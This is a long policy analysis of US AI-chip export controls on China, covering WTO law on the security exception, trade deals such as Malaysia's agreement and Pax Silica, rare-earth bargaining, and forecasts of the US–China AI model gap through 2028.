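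The Communist Party's proposals for the 15th Five-Year Plan (2026–2030) call for "extraordinary measures" for breakthroughs in chips and other key technologies. They also promote "AI Plus", a campaign to spread AI through industry, research and public services. Wide use of AI creates demand for inference, which suits Huawei's chips better than training does. This demand gives Huawei a large market without having to match Nvidia's best products, but it leaves fewer chips for training frontier models.

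Self-sufficiency is a popular measure of success, but it can rise just because imports fall. A country that makes 10 chips and imports 90 is 10% self-sufficient. If its imports fall to 14 and it still makes 10, it becomes 42% self-sufficient with less than a quarter as many chips. Kumar and Sahu report that China's self-sufficiency in AI chips rose from under 10% in 2020 to 41% in 2025. China's output did grow, but part of that rise may reflect lost imports.

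Beijing's decision to hold back the H20 and H200 complicates the critics' argument because it shows that the Chinese government will protect Huawei's market even when Washington allows sales. The critics can answer that the controls made Beijing this protective. But if they are right, lifting the controls now would not restore the trust that existed before 2022.

### The Cold War comparison

From 1949 to 1994, the United States and its allies restricted sales of strategic goods to communist countries through the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls (CoCom). Soviet engineers responded much as the critics would predict, by developing domestic substitutes and copying Western designs, including IBM's mainframe computers. They still stayed years behind in microelectronics. Some restricted goods got through, most famously when a Toshiba subsidiary sold the Soviet Union machine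 tools for making quieter submarine propellers. Even so, CoCom's history is evidence that a large country with excellent scientists can fail to catch up for decades.

The comparison with the Soviet Union fails because the incentives differ. Soviet factories worked to a plan and gained little from a better product, so their failure may have had more to do with central planning than with CoCom. China has competing private companies, the group that responded most strongly to the 2007 rule. China is also a huge customer, whereas the Soviet Union bought little Western technology, so restricting sales costs chipmakers today much more than it cost Western companies then. That gives allied governments a stronger reason to resist controls. *Hard Then, Harder Now* (2025) questions whether controls on China will be as powerful as their advocates expect.

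Washington's position is stronger in one respect than it was then, because chipmaking now depends on a few companies, such as ASML and TSMC, that nobody can quickly replace. But CoCom's members worked from a common list, whereas Washington has often imposed controls first and persuaded its allies later.

### When a later gain would outweigh an earlier loss

The controls could reduce China's computing power for years but eventually leave it with a stronger chip industry. Whether China would benefit overall depends on the size of each effect and how much the later years matter.

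Suppose that the controls reduce China's share of the world's computing power by the same amount every year from 2023 to 2032, and that a stronger chip industry then raises its share above what it would otherwise have been. If the yearly gain equals the earlier yearly loss, the gains offset the losses by the end of 2042. If the gain is half as large, this takes until the end of 2052. Ten years of losses is not a pessimistic assumption, since Epoch AI doubts that China will have an EUV machine in use before 2030.

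These dates treat computing power in 2040 as no less valuable than computing power in 2025. With a yearly discount rate of r, even a gain that lasts forever outweighs the loss only if:

yearly gain ÷ yearly loss > (1 + r)^10 − 1

At a discount rate of 3%, which is common for public investments, the later gain needs to be about a third of the loss. At 7% it needs to be about as large as the loss, and at 20% more than five times as large. If the controls reduce China's share of the world's computing power by 10 percentage points, a 20% rate would require a later gain of 52 points, which is hardly possible.

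A discount rate as high as 20% would suit someone who sees about a one-in-six chance each year that AI will permanently settle the contest between the two countries. People who expect AI to transform the world within a few years therefore have reason to favour the controls, even if they accept that the controls will eventually strengthen Huawei. Those who expect AI to spread slowly, as electricity did, have more reason to worry about the controls' effects in the 2040s.

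The gain in this calculation is only the extra capacity that the controls cause. Beijing was already subsidising chipmakers, so much of China's progress would have happened without the controls. None of these studies estimates how much.

The effects that the controls had before 2026 should not affect decisions made now. Selling China more Nvidia chips would immediately increase its computing power, while Beijing's purchasing rules would still protect much of Huawei's market. The critics' argument is therefore a weaker reason to relax the chip controls now than it was to avoid them in 2022. Selling advanced chipmaking tools would take customers from Chinese toolmakers, but it would also let SMIC and CXMT produce more of the chips and memory that Huawei lacks.

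## WTO law: why trade rules have not lifted the controls

China argues that the chip controls break international trade law. In December 2022, two months after the first controls, it filed a complaint at the World Trade Organization (WTO), which administers the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT) and settles disputes between its members. The complaint has not led the US to lift the controls, partly because a country that loses a WTO case can now prevent the ruling from taking effect, and partly because trade law may allow the controls.

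### Articles XI and XXI

GATT Article XI forbids members to restrict imports from or exports to one another, except through duties, taxes or other charges. It covers restrictions made through "export licences or other measures". It has exceptions for things like food shortages, but not for national security.

Article XXI provides that exception. Under paragraph (b), a member may take "any action which it considers necessary for the protection of its essential security interests". The action must also fit one of three descriptions:

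- (i) it relates to nuclear materials;
- (ii) it relates to trade in arms, or to trade in other goods "carried on directly or indirectly for the purpose of supplying a military establishment";
- (iii) it is "taken in time of war or other emergency in international relations".

The United States reads "which it considers" as leaving the whole judgement to the country that invokes the exception. Most other governments that have argued the point think a panel can at least check whether the action fits one of the three descriptions.

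### How far China's complaint has gone

China's complaint (DS615) began on 12 December 2022 with a request for consultations, the compulsory first stage of a dispute. It challenged the October 2022 rule, the American export control statute and the listing of Chinese companies. Besides Article XI, it relied on Article I, which requires members to treat their trading partners equally, and on agreements covering services, investment and patents. China accused Washington of using security as a pretext for preserving its technological lead.

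The United States agreed to talk but replied that national security is a political matter that the WTO cannot review. The WTO's annual report listed the dispute as "in consultations" at the end of 2022. China revised its complaint in February 2023 and expanded it to cover newer controls in September 2023 and January 2025, according to Jaffe's *Export Controls Under the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade* (2026). The complaint had not gone to a panel, the group of experts who hear a dispute, when Jaffe wrote. The US Trade Representative's case page, *Measures on Certain Semiconductor and other Products, and Related Services and Technologies*, lists the case as pending and has no entries after February 2023.

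The United States cannot be the cause of the delay in China's complaint. A complainant may ask for a panel 60 days after requesting consultations. The other side can block the first request, as the United States did on 24 November 2026 when Brazil requested a panel on American tariffs, but a second request succeeds unless every member opposes it. China could therefore have had a panel in 2023.

China probably had several reasons not to request a panel. Winning would have had little effect, and China risked a defeat that would have given the controls legal approval. Beijing also restricts exports of some minerals on security grounds, so it might not want a panel to read the security exception narrowly. Since January 2026, Chinese customs officers have been blocking H200s that Washington had licensed, which gives Beijing another reason because Article XI also covers imports.

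China's last addition to the complaint also predates the H200 policy and the remote-access rule. A panel could not rule on either measure unless China first added it to the complaint or began a new case.

### Would the controls breach Article XI?

A panel would first ask whether the American licence requirement is a restriction. Two earlier rulings suggest that it is. In 1988 a GATT panel found that Japan had restricted exports of semiconductors by taking up to three months to issue licences. In 1999 a WTO panel held that India's import licensing was a restriction because officials could refuse applications. BIS can also refuse any application for an advanced chip, even under case-by-case review.

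The United States could answer that Article XI was meant to cover licences that share out a quota, not licences that protect security. Jaffe finds some support for this in a case about Chinese rare earths, in which the United States, the European Union and Japan used Article XI against China's export quotas but not against its rules on which companies could export. South Korea took the opposite view in 2019, when it invoked Article XI against Japanese security controls on chipmaking chemicals. It withdrew the case in 2023 before any ruling.

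The H200 policy makes the American answer harder to defend because it caps shipments to China at half the volume shipped to American customers, which is very close to a quota.

China's claim under Article I looks simple, since a Chinese buyer needs a licence for chips that a German buyer can buy without one. But no panel has applied that article to security controls on exports.

Malaysia, Brazil and the three other countries that the November 2026 rule singles out could bring similar claims, because Article XI protects exports to them as much as exports to China.

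A breach of Article XI would not decide the case. In a 2012 ruling on Chinese raw materials, a panel accepted that a licence can be lawful if it only carries out a measure that another article justifies. Jaffe therefore expects the result to depend on Article XXI.

### How panels have read the security exception

Governments avoided testing the exception for decades. In 1949 Czechoslovakia complained that the United States was refusing export licences for Eastern Europe, and warned that the exception would have no limit because almost anything could count as "war potential". GATT members rejected the complaint by 17 votes to 1 without examining whether the refusals broke the equal-treatment rule.

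No panel interpreted the exception until 2019. There have since been four main rulings:

| Ruling | Measure | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Russia – Traffic in Transit, April 2019 | Russian limits on Ukrainian goods crossing Russia | Excused, because there was an emergency |
| Saudi Arabia – Intellectual Property Rights, June 2020 | Barriers to Qataris enforcing their rights in Saudi Arabia; refusal to prosecute a pirate broadcaster | Barriers excused, refusal not |
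| United States – Steel and Aluminium, December 2022 | Tariffs on metals | Not excused, because there was no emergency |
| United States – Origin Marking, December 2022 | Requirement to label Hong Kong goods "China" | Not excused, because there was no emergency |

In its case, Russia argued that the panel had no authority to examine its security measures. Of the other countries that commented, only the United States opposed review, according to HSF Kramer's *Landmark ruling on the WTO national security exception* (2019). The United States accepted that the panel had jurisdiction but said there was no legal standard for judging what a country considers essential to its security.

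Ukraine replied that this would let the accused country decide its own case. China also wanted panels to be able to review such claims, but urged "extreme caution" to avoid weakening a country's right to protect itself.

The panel ruled that a country largely decides for itself what its security interests are and what protects them, provided that it acts in good faith and the measure is plausibly connected to those interests. But the panel decides whether there is an emergency. A measure can also fail the good-faith test, as it did in the Saudi case, where the panel saw no plausible connection between preventing terrorism and letting a company pirate Qatari television.

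Both American cases depended on the meaning of "emergency". In the Hong Kong case, the panel defined it as "a breakdown or near-breakdown in the relations between states" and found that American concern about human rights in Hong Kong did not meet that standard. The steel ruling came out three days before China filed its complaint about chips. Kanth (2022) reported in *Trade* that Washington rejected the steel ruling and kept the tariffs.

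A spokesperson for the US Trade Representative said the same about chips that month: "the WTO is not the appropriate forum" for national security (quoted in TechNode's *China seeks shelter from WTO against US chip sanctions* (2022)). The American reading fits the words "which it considers", and judges in Geneva are poorly placed to assess military intelligence. But if each country could decide for itself whether the exception applied, the three descriptions in paragraph (b) would serve no purpose, and any member could escape any obligation by citing national security.

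### Would the exception cover chips?

The United States would easily show an essential security interest, since no panel has yet rejected one. It could also show a plausible connection between that interest and the controls. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Export Controls on Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2023) gives the controls' purpose as restricting China's military modernisation.

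China could support a claim of bad faith by citing decisions that look commercial, such as Washington's deal for a share of Nvidia's H20 revenue and the H200 policy's priority for American orders. But a panel that requires only a plausible connection would probably not find them decisive.

The controls would then have to fit one of the three descriptions. An "emergency" would be hard to prove after the 2022 rulings, especially between two governments that have agreed a trade truce. Jaffe thinks the United States would have a stronger case under the second description, supplying a military establishment. He uses a test proposed by the legal scholar Kentaro Ikeda, based on how likely the goods are to reach a military, how sensitive and specialised they are, and whether there is military tension.

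Washington has some support on the first part of that test, because Reuters reported in 2024 that Chinese military bodies had obtained Nvidia chips despite the controls. Its case on the second part is weaker, since an H200 is an ordinary commercial product. A panel would have to decide whether a rule covering a whole country "relates to" military supply when most of the chips would be used for chatbots and video recommendations. China's policy of military-civil fusion helps the American case, but the newer concerns about disinformation have less to do with military supply.

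No panel has interpreted this part of the exception. Jaffe rates the American defence as between likely to succeed and a close call, which seems fair.

### What China would gain by winning

A panel's report takes effect only when WTO members adopt it, and they cannot adopt it while an appeal is pending. Appeals go to the Appellate Body, which needs three members to hear a case. It has had fewer since December 2019 because the United States blocks all appointments, and one objection is enough to block an appointment. A country that loses can therefore appeal to a body with no members, and the ruling never takes effect. The United States did this with the steel and Hong Kong rulings in January 2023.

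On 24 November 2026, Colombia, on behalf of 132 members, made the 102nd proposal to start filling the seats on the WTO's Appellate Body, according to WTO's *Brazil requests dispute panel regarding additional duties imposed by the United States* (2026). The United States refused again. It says the body created obligations that members never agreed to, and cites 56 examples from 2000 to 2019. James Bacchus, an American who once served on the body, suggests another motive. Kanth quotes him as saying that its absence spares the United States sanctions over the metal tariffs that would probably have amounted to billions of dollars a year.

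China and some other WTO members have agreed to send appeals in disputes among themselves to arbitrators, under the Multi-Party Interim Appeal Arbitration Arrangement. The United States has not joined, so the arrangement cannot help China in DS615. The European Union and Japan have joined, so a Chinese complaint about Dutch or Japanese limits on chipmaking tools could end in a binding decision, though those governments could also invoke Article XXI.

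Even a working Appellate Body could not have ordered BIS to issue a licence. If the United States had lost and kept the controls, the WTO could only have authorised China to retaliate, for example with tariffs, up to the value of its lost trade, and China already retaliates without permission. WTO remedies also don't compensate for past losses, and Kanth expected the case to last three or four years. If the computing power used to train frontier models grows fivefold a year, it increases 125-fold in three years.

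The WTO's paralysis matters less for chips than for tariffs, because no GATT or WTO body has ever ruled against export controls imposed for security reasons, even in the 24 years when the Appellate Body was hearing cases. The United States might have been more cautious if it had expected binding review, but it kept strict controls on the Soviet bloc throughout the GATT's first four decades.

### Yaoundé and the reform talks

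WTO members missed their own 2024 deadline for repairing dispute settlement. Trade ministers next met in Yaoundé, Cameroon, from 26 to 30 March 2026. Their conference ended with no overall declaration and no agreement on its main priorities, according to the World Economic Forum's *MC14 in Yaoundé* (2026). A draft declaration and work plan on reform went back to Geneva unfinished.

The main disagreement was over a ban on customs duties on electronic transmissions, such as downloaded software. The United States wanted a long extension, but Brazil would accept only about two years (Down To Earth, *WTO MC14*, 2026), and the ban lapsed.

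In June the WTO appointed ambassadors to lead talks on decision-making, basic principles, development and fair competition. The General Council, which runs the organisation between conferences, met in October and made no concrete decisions (Law360's *WTO General Council Meeting Concludes Without Decisions*). Later that month members were still discussing how to organise the talks. Trade β Blog's *WTO REFORM* (2026) describes the talks as "treading water" until political conditions allow real progress, and says some kind of outcome is due at the next ministerial conference in 2028.

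Talks on dispute settlement are separate and have moved even less. Trade β Blog's *TIMELINE* (2026) records no reported progress since December 2024. In October members held an information session whose topics included making panel reports final. That would stop members from appealing to an appeals body with no members, but it would need US consent. According to Trade β Blog's *General Council chair acknowledges WTO reform schedule is ‘overloaded’* (2026), the United States' priority is to change the equal-treatment rule. China relies on that rule in its complaint.

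### What "post-WTO" means

The WTO still exists, and its agreements are still in force. "Post-WTO" is accurate only as a description of a trading system in which a member can break the rules without facing a binding judgment. Some of the organisation's functions have stopped and others continue:

| Function | State in late 2026 |
|---|---|
| Appeals to the Appellate Body | Stopped in December 2019 |
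| Binding rulings against a member that appeals | Stopped, except among members of the interim arrangement |
| Panel hearings and reports | Working |
| New rules agreed by all members | Close to a standstill |
| Committees and notification of trade measures | Working, though members do not report everything |
| Existing obligations on tariffs, restrictions and equal treatment | Still law, but hard to enforce against the United States |

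China still uses the parts of the WTO system that work. In July 2026 it obtained a panel report in a case about Turkish restrictions on electric vehicles, and China and Turkey have asked the WTO to postpone the report's adoption while they negotiate. At a regular WTO meeting in 2023, China demanded that the United States, Japan and the Netherlands notify the organization of their agreement on chip restrictions (The Business Standard's *China calls for WTO review of US-led chip export restrictions*).

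Before 1995, countries traded under a similar system, in which the losing side could veto a GATT panel's report. Governments still settled many disputes because they wanted others to follow the rules too. That incentive is weak for the chip controls, which the US government considers more important than the trade it loses.

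## Trade agreements and third countries: whether isolation is being made permanent

If no trade court can make Washington lift the chip controls, they will last as long as the American government wants them and enough other governments go along. One view is that the decay of the trading system helps the US, because Washington is free to use tariff threats to write China's exclusion into agreements, licences and alliances that outlast any one government. The opposing view is that countries facing an unpredictable America will hedge and sell to both sides, which leaves China with ways out of isolation. Both views can be tested against the agreements and what governments did when Washington asked for help.

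### The clause Malaysia signed

Malaysia made the most explicit promise. On 26 October 2025 it signed the *Agreement Between the United States of America and Malaysia on Reciprocal Trade* (American Presidency Project, 2025). Article 5.2 requires Malaysia to "align with all unilateral export controls in force by the United States". Malaysia must also stop its companies from "backfilling", or selling what the controls bar American companies from selling. The article doesn't specify whether "in force" means on the day of signing or at any later time. If it includes later controls, Malaysia would have had to write the November 2026 limits on renting chips to Chinese companies into its own law.

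Washington gave little in return. If it decides that Malaysia is cooperating, it "may" take this into account when applying its export controls. It can end the agreement and restore tariffs if Malaysia signs a trade deal with another country that "jeopardizes essential U.S. interests". RANE (2026), a risk consultancy, reports that Malaysian critics attacked this "poison pill" as a threat to sovereignty.

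The government and opposition disagreed about how much Malaysia had promised, mainly in Article 5.1, which concerns American restrictions on imports from third countries. Tengku Zafrul, then trade minister, said that Malaysia had to act only "if necessary" and on shared concerns, while the opposition politician Azmin Ali said that it would have to block Chinese imports whenever Washington did (The Nation Thailand, *Malaysia defends US trade pact dubbed ‘act of surrender’ amid sovereignty concerns*). Under the text, Malaysia "shall" adopt an equivalent measure or agree a timeline for one, which is closer to Azmin's reading, though the text also refers to a "shared" concern.

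Either country can leave with 180 days' notice. The agreement sets up no tribunal, so a country that thinks the other has broken a promise can only consult and then act under its own law. In practice, Washington's means of enforcement was the threat of higher tariffs.

The US Supreme Court removed most of that threat on 20 February 2026, when it ruled that the emergency-powers law behind the tariffs did not authorise them. Malaysia had accepted a 19% tariff, with exemptions for about 12% of its exports to the United States, according to The Nation Thailand's *Malaysia says US trade pact no longer applies after tariff ruling*. Washington then imposed a temporary worldwide tariff of no more than 15%, so for most goods Malaysia's negotiated rate was now higher than the rate it would have faced without an agreement.

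On 15 March Malaysia's new trade minister declared the agreement "null and void". His government retreated from that statement the next day but confirmed it on 17 March, according to CSIS's *The Latest on Southeast Asia*. RANE noted that neither side had sent a formal notice of termination, so the agreement's status was unclear. But Malaysia had never ratified it, according to Griffith University's *Malaysia and the United States*, and it could not enter into force until both countries had completed their legal procedures, so its export-control clause was never binding.

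Other partners reacted differently. Cambodia, which had signed its agreement on the same day, said it would go ahead with ratification, according to Wester and Snedden of the Asia Society. Cambodia is not among the five countries where BIS sees a high risk of diversion, so its promises matter less for chips. South Korea said the framework of its deal had survived (Bloomberg Government's *South Korea Says US Trade Deal Still Intact After Tariff Ruling*, 2026). Washington has also opened investigations into Malaysia and other Southeast Asian countries. These could bring tariffs back under a different law, and the promises might return with them.

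Malaysia's own rules may last longer than its promise to the United States. In July 2025, three months before Malaysia signed the agreement, its trade ministry began requiring a permit to export or trans-ship American AI chips. That requirement is based on Malaysian law and did not depend on the tariff deal.

### Pax Silica

Pax Silica is an American-led group of countries that aims to secure the supply chains behind AI, from minerals and energy to chips and data centres. The United States, Britain, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Australia and Israel signed its declaration in December 2025. ITIF's *Tracking Pax Silica’s Evolution* (2026) counts 25 signatories by August 2026. According to MLex's *US publishes list of nations signing Pax Silica AI declaration* (2026), 35 countries signed a separate statement on AI favouring growth over strict regulation.

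Pax Silica's founding members did not include the Netherlands, home of ASML, or Taiwan, home of TSMC. Taiwan and the European Union attended the launch as guests (NE Global's *U.S. launches “Pax Silica” initiative to unleash AI potential*). A group meant to block China's access to chips would have needed the Netherlands and Taiwan as members from the start.

Some Indian commentators called Pax Silica a "club" whose members could enforce chokepoints in the chip supply chain. Carnegie Endowment (2026) replies that the State Department had always presented it as more about AI than semiconductors. Pax Silica's stated purpose is to reduce the world's dependence on China (Jewish Insider, *State Department champions economic initiative uniting allies toward AI, tech collaboration*, 2026). This differs from keeping chips out of China, but the two aims are connected because if members can get minerals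 elsewhere, Beijing has less to threaten them with when Washington tightens the controls.

ITIF describes the declaration as a framework for coordination. A government that loses interest can stop coordinating. The mines, refineries and factories that members build together would be harder to abandon, but they take years to build.

Membership has not exempted any country from American licence requirements either. Singapore was a founder, yet BIS included it among the five countries in the November 2026 rule. Qatar and the United Arab Emirates were the eighth and ninth signatories (Hudson Institute, 2026). They still need licences for advanced chips because the same rule restored older requirements that cover most of the Middle East.

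### Dutch and Japanese tools

The controls that most limit China's own chipmaking are Dutch and Japanese restrictions on exports of chipmaking machines. Both countries impose these under their own laws, not under Pax Silica or the trade agreements. No treaty obliges them to keep the restrictions, so a new Dutch government could license more machines for China.

It would still run a risk, because Washington could use the foreign direct product rule to limit what ASML sells.

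China can also put economic pressure on Europe. In the autumn of 2025, the Dutch government issued an order giving it control over decisions at Nexperia, a Chinese-owned chipmaker in the Netherlands. China then blocked exports from Nexperia's Chinese plants, and European carmakers warned of a shortage of simple chips. The Dutch government suspended its order that November. The case gave European governments a reason to be careful about joining the next American restriction, even though Nexperia makes nothing that could train an AI model.

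The hedging argument is strongest for chipmaking tools. Bonnet and colleagues found that when the United States imposed controls alone, exports of chipmaking equipment from the European Union, Japan and Singapore rose. Other countries can undercut American controls on tools because they make good tools themselves, but they have no comparable substitute for Nvidia's chips.

### How third countries answered the November rule

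That difference helps explain why Southeast Asia complied so readily. Malaysia repudiated its trade agreement in March, but in November it told data centres to follow the American chip rules. It had attracted nearly $100 billion of data-centre investment since 2021 (CNA's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules* (2026)), and the data centres are worth much less without Nvidia's chips. The government asked Washington for clarification and began investigating alleged re-exports. Industry leaders wanted guidance and financial help (The Star's *Clearer US chip rules sought* (2026)).

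Singapore also chose to negotiate. Its digital minister, Josephine Teo, said the authorities were discussing the rule with Washington and wanted legitimate businesses to keep "trusted access" to AI infrastructure (Ng, *S’pore studying US chip export restrictions, seeking ‘trusted access’ for legitimate businesses*, 2026). The government said in a statement that it did not condone companies using their links with Singapore to get around other countries' laws (Ang, *Singapore defends status as a ‘trusted business hub’*, 2026).

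Singapore's home affairs ministry complained that American investigators had done little to help with its own inquiries, especially the one involving Super Micro. But Teo also spoke of helping OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind to expand in Singapore. Because Singapore hopes to host American laboratories, it has a strong reason not to shelter Chinese ones.

American politics had a large influence on the rule. *Singapore presses US on new AI chip export rules* (Stan, 2026) reports that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick put off adding Singapore to the list several times, until the Megaspeed scandal drew criticism of his department. Under a different secretary, or with less press attention, Singapore might have been left out.

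The Gulf states have also moved towards Washington. At the Pax Silica summit in June 2026, a State Department official said the United States was working closely with the United Arab Emirates through an "AI Acceleration Partnership" (The National's *At the US Institute of Peace, the US announced new initiatives*, 2026). The Emirates want far more advanced chips than China could supply.

Data centres built for Chinese customers are in a worse position than their host governments. A photograph in *Singapore studying new US rules on AI chip exports* (Garekar, 2026) shows that Megaspeed was still building a large one in Kota Tinggi, Malaysia, in late October. Some operators with Chinese tenants are already trying to sell their chips.

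The land, power connections and cooling systems remain useful. American companies, which are exempt from the five-country licences, are the obvious new tenants. Once those companies sign leases for several years, Chinese developers would not get their old capacity back if the rule were lifted. They would have to wait for the leases to end, outbid the tenants or pay for new buildings.

None of these responses amounts to firm support for isolating China. Malaysia and Singapore complied with a rule about American chips, and both still trade heavily with China. If Huawei could offer them large numbers of competitive chips, they would give up more by complying with US demands.

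### What China can offer instead

Huawei can't yet do that because it could not meet demand within China in 2026, so every Ascend chip it exports is one fewer for a Chinese developer. Political pressure is another obstacle. In May 2025 a Malaysian deputy minister announced a national AI system running on Ascend chips, and her office withdrew the statement within days. That month BIS had warned that using Ascend chips could break American export rules because Huawei probably made them with American technology.

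Open-weight models are easier to export because they need no licence or shipment. DeepSeek has released the weights of V4-Pro, and a public software project supports running it on several Huawei systems, according to Tao. A company in Jakarta can therefore use a Chinese model on whatever chips it has. Releasing weights gives China influence over which models people build on, but it brings Chinese developers no computing power, and little revenue if users run the models themselves.

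In July 2025 Chinese Premier Li Qiang also proposed a world organisation for AI cooperation, which China wanted to base in Shanghai. It could help China spread its models and shape technical standards, especially in countries that resent US export licensing, but it could not make up for the Nvidia chips China lacks.

Third countries can thus buy models from both the United States and China, but they are much less able to do so with advanced chips. Of the ways third countries could keep dealing with both sides, selling computing power to Chinese laboratories would matter most to those laboratories, and Washington has just made that much riskier for foreign companies.

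### Rare earths and the pauses in American controls

China's strongest leverage in return is its control of materials. It refines most of the world's rare earths, a group of metals used in magnets, weapons and electronics. It began restricting exports of some of them in April 2025, in retaliation for American tariffs, and greatly widened the restrictions that October.

Washington paused three technology controls in 2025 while it was negotiating over these materials:

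| American control | Time in force before the pause | Link to minerals |
|---|---|---|
| Licences for chip-design software, May 2025 | about 6 weeks | Lifted in July after China agreed to resume rare-earth exports |
| Licence requirement for Nvidia's H20, April 2025 | about 3 months | Lutnick said in July that resuming sales was part of a deal on magnets |
| Restrictions on subsidiaries of blacklisted companies, September 2025 | about 6 weeks | Suspended in exchange for a pause in China's October controls |

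The link is clearest for the subsidiary rule, because one document sets out both sides of the exchange. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Strikes Deal on Economic and Trade Relations* (2025) states that China would suspend its October controls and issue general licences for rare earths, gallium, germanium, antimony and graphite, and that the United States would suspend its subsidiary rule for a year from 10 November. For the H20, Nvidia's lobbying may have mattered as much as magnets did.

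All three controls were new when Washington paused them. China has not won removal of the older limits on chip performance, high-bandwidth memory or chipmaking tools, and the White House document lists no concession on them. The January 2026 policy on the H200 did relax an older control, but it was not in that document either. Beijing then kept most of the chips out, which suggests it had not bargained for them.

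China kept its own leverage. In May 2026 it was still tightly restricting some rare earths, including yttrium and scandium, which chipmakers use, under the April 2025 controls (BusinessWorld's *China has agreed to address US concerns over rare earth shortages*, 2026). The White House had described the 2025 deal as the "de facto removal" of Chinese controls. Chinese officials, like those at BIS, can use licensing to slow or speed up shipments without changing a published rule.

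### What the summits recorded about chips

Trump and Xi met in Beijing in May 2026, in Washington in September and in Shenzhen on 19 November. A Shanghai scholar quoted in Michigan Public's *The aftermath of Trump-Xi summit* (2026) said China went into the May meeting wanting semiconductors and jet engines. Afterwards, the White House said China would address shortages of yttrium, scandium, neodymium and indium. S&P Global (2026) found no mention of a rare-earth deal in China's follow-up statements.

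The May and September meetings produced a framework for $30 billion of tariff reductions, better communication about AI risks and an extension of the trade truce to 10 January 2027, according to Ng's *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (2026). The disputes over AI chips and export controls remained. The Shenzhen talks, which also included Vladimir Putin, brought no new agreement on tariffs, rare earths or advanced technology (EconoTimes, *Trump-Xi-Putin Shenzhen Summit Leaves Tariffs And Chip Controls Unresolved*, 2026).

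Washington and Beijing have instead been renewing their 2025 deal for about two months at a time. On 9 November China extended its rare-earth waivers (AsiaOne's *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January*, 2026). The same day, the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) extended the US suspension under the deal to 10 January. BIS did this without first asking for public comment, as the law allows, and it could end the suspension just as quickly.

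The remote-access rule tested the bargain a week later. China's commerce ministry objected to the rule on 17 November, but on 24 November it extended the suspension of its ban on sending gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States. The extension lasts until 27 January (Xinhua's *China continues suspending part of control measures on dual-use items export*, 2026). A separate ban on exports for American military use stayed in force (Global Times' *China extends suspension of dual-use item export control on strategic metals*, 2026).

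Beijing therefore did not immediately use these minerals to punish Washington for restricting rentals. It may be saving the threat for January, or it may value the truce more than the rented chips. Cutting off minerals also makes buyers look for other suppliers sooner, so the threat is most useful if China seldom carries it out.

Trump and Xi are due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December, where the rental rule could be the next new control that Washington offers to pause. The politics are less favourable to China than in 2025. Trump's economic adviser Kevin Hassett said in late November that Washington would tighten the controls if it confirmed that some of the most advanced chips had reached China.

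### Which measures would be hard to undo

| Measure | How it could end | Durability |
|---|---|---|
| Malaysia's promise to align with US export controls | Never took effect; 180 days' notice if it had | Easily reversed |
| Pax Silica declaration | A member stops taking part | Easily reversed |
| Suspensions of US subsidiary rules and Chinese mineral controls | Lapse in January 2027 unless renewed | Easily reversed |
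| November 2026 rental rule and five-country licences | BIS amends or stops enforcing them | Easily reversed in law, costly in politics |
| US controls on chips, memory and tools since 2022 | BIS amends them | Costly to reverse |
| Dutch and Japanese tool controls | Each government changes its own rules | Costly to reverse |
| Data centres re-let to American companies | Leases end | Costly to reverse |
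| Remote Access Security Act and MATCH Act | Congress repeals them | Lasting, if they pass |
| New Chinese chip factories; new mineral supply outside China | Owners close them | Lasting |

The table offers little evidence that treaties are making China's isolation permanent. The promise that came closest to doing so collapsed within five months because it depended on a tariff that an American court struck down. Hedging by third countries has not done much to reduce China's isolation either, at least for chips, because the countries most able to rent them to China depend on Washington for their supply.

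The older controls have lasted because both American parties want them. BIS could repeal the October 2022 restrictions at any time, yet they have stayed in force through a change of party in the White House. The House also passed the Remote Access Security Act with large majorities of both parties. Michael McCaul, a Republican congressman, expects legislation on chip exports to have bipartisan support in the next Congress too. If he is right, a later president who wanted to trade the rental restrictions for rare earths would need Congress's consent or a waiver in the law.

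## Forecasts of the gap after 2026

Most forecasts of the gap depend on a condition, such as Washington tightening the controls or American companies preventing distillation of their models. News reports often repeat the predicted gap without the condition.

### Where the nine-month figure comes from

On 27 November 2026, Ahmed wrote that Chinese models might fall behind by up to nine months. The News International's *US chip curbs and distillation crackdown slow Chinese AI model rollouts* (2026) had reported the source of that figure a day earlier. In October, DeepSeek researchers estimated internally that their lag of three to six months could grow to nine if they lost all access to distillation. The estimate covers only DeepSeek and is not a forecast of the chip controls' effect.

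The expected increase in the gap is more useful than the total, because DeepSeek's starting point is a smaller lag than the eight months CAISI measured for V4. Adding DeepSeek's three to six months to CAISI's figure gives a lag of 11 to 14 months. An increase of that size is plausible, since the theory's formula implies that distillation helped V4-Pro by roughly two to nine months.

On 29 November, CNBC published a forecast that the gap would widen through 2027. Tao relayed it in the Global Times the next day without giving a number or naming an analyst. CNBC cited tighter access to Nvidia's chips and limits on distillation as the causes. Reuters had given the same two causes on 26 November, so the two reports may not be independent.

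### Other dated forecasts

Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper with two scenarios, gives the longest lag of any of these forecasts. In one scenario, Washington stops smuggling, closes foreign data centres to Chinese developers and curbs distillation. In the other, it leaves these routes open or loosens the controls. McGuire's roadmap comparison includes a forecast for single chips. Some Chinese executives have given odds, according to a Wall Street Journal report retold on the news page of MEXC, a cryptocurrency exchange.

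| Date | Forecaster | Method | Condition | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Late 2025 | McGuire | Company roadmaps | Both companies keep to their plans | Best American chip 17 times as powerful as Huawei's by 2027, up from 5 times |
| January 2026 | Chinese industry leaders | Personal judgement | None stated | 20% chance or less of overtaking OpenAI and Anthropic within a few years |
| May 2026 | Anthropic | Policy scenarios | Controls tighten and distillation falls | American lead of 12 to 24 months in 2028 |
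| May 2026 | Anthropic | Policy scenarios | Routes stay open | Lead of a few months in 2028 |
| October 2026 | DeepSeek researchers | Internal estimate | Distillation ends completely | Lag of 9 months |
| November 2026 | Moonshot | Company planning | All computing abroad is lost | A year or more between major models, instead of six months |

Anthropic gives no calculation for its range of 12 to 24 months. The paper cites an estimate that tighter controls would give the United States about 11 times China's compute. By the formula, if effective compute grows 15-fold a year, an 11-fold advantage gives a lead of about 11 months. A 24-month lead would require a 225-fold advantage, so American methods would also have to be about 20 times as efficient as Chinese ones. Anthropic expects an advantage in chips to become an advantage in methods, but this would have to happen quickly to produce a 24-month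 lead.

### How earlier forecasts turned out

In late 2025 some analysts predicted that Nvidia's Blackwell systems would widen the gap in 2026. American laboratories were installing them in large numbers, and Chinese companies could not legally import them.

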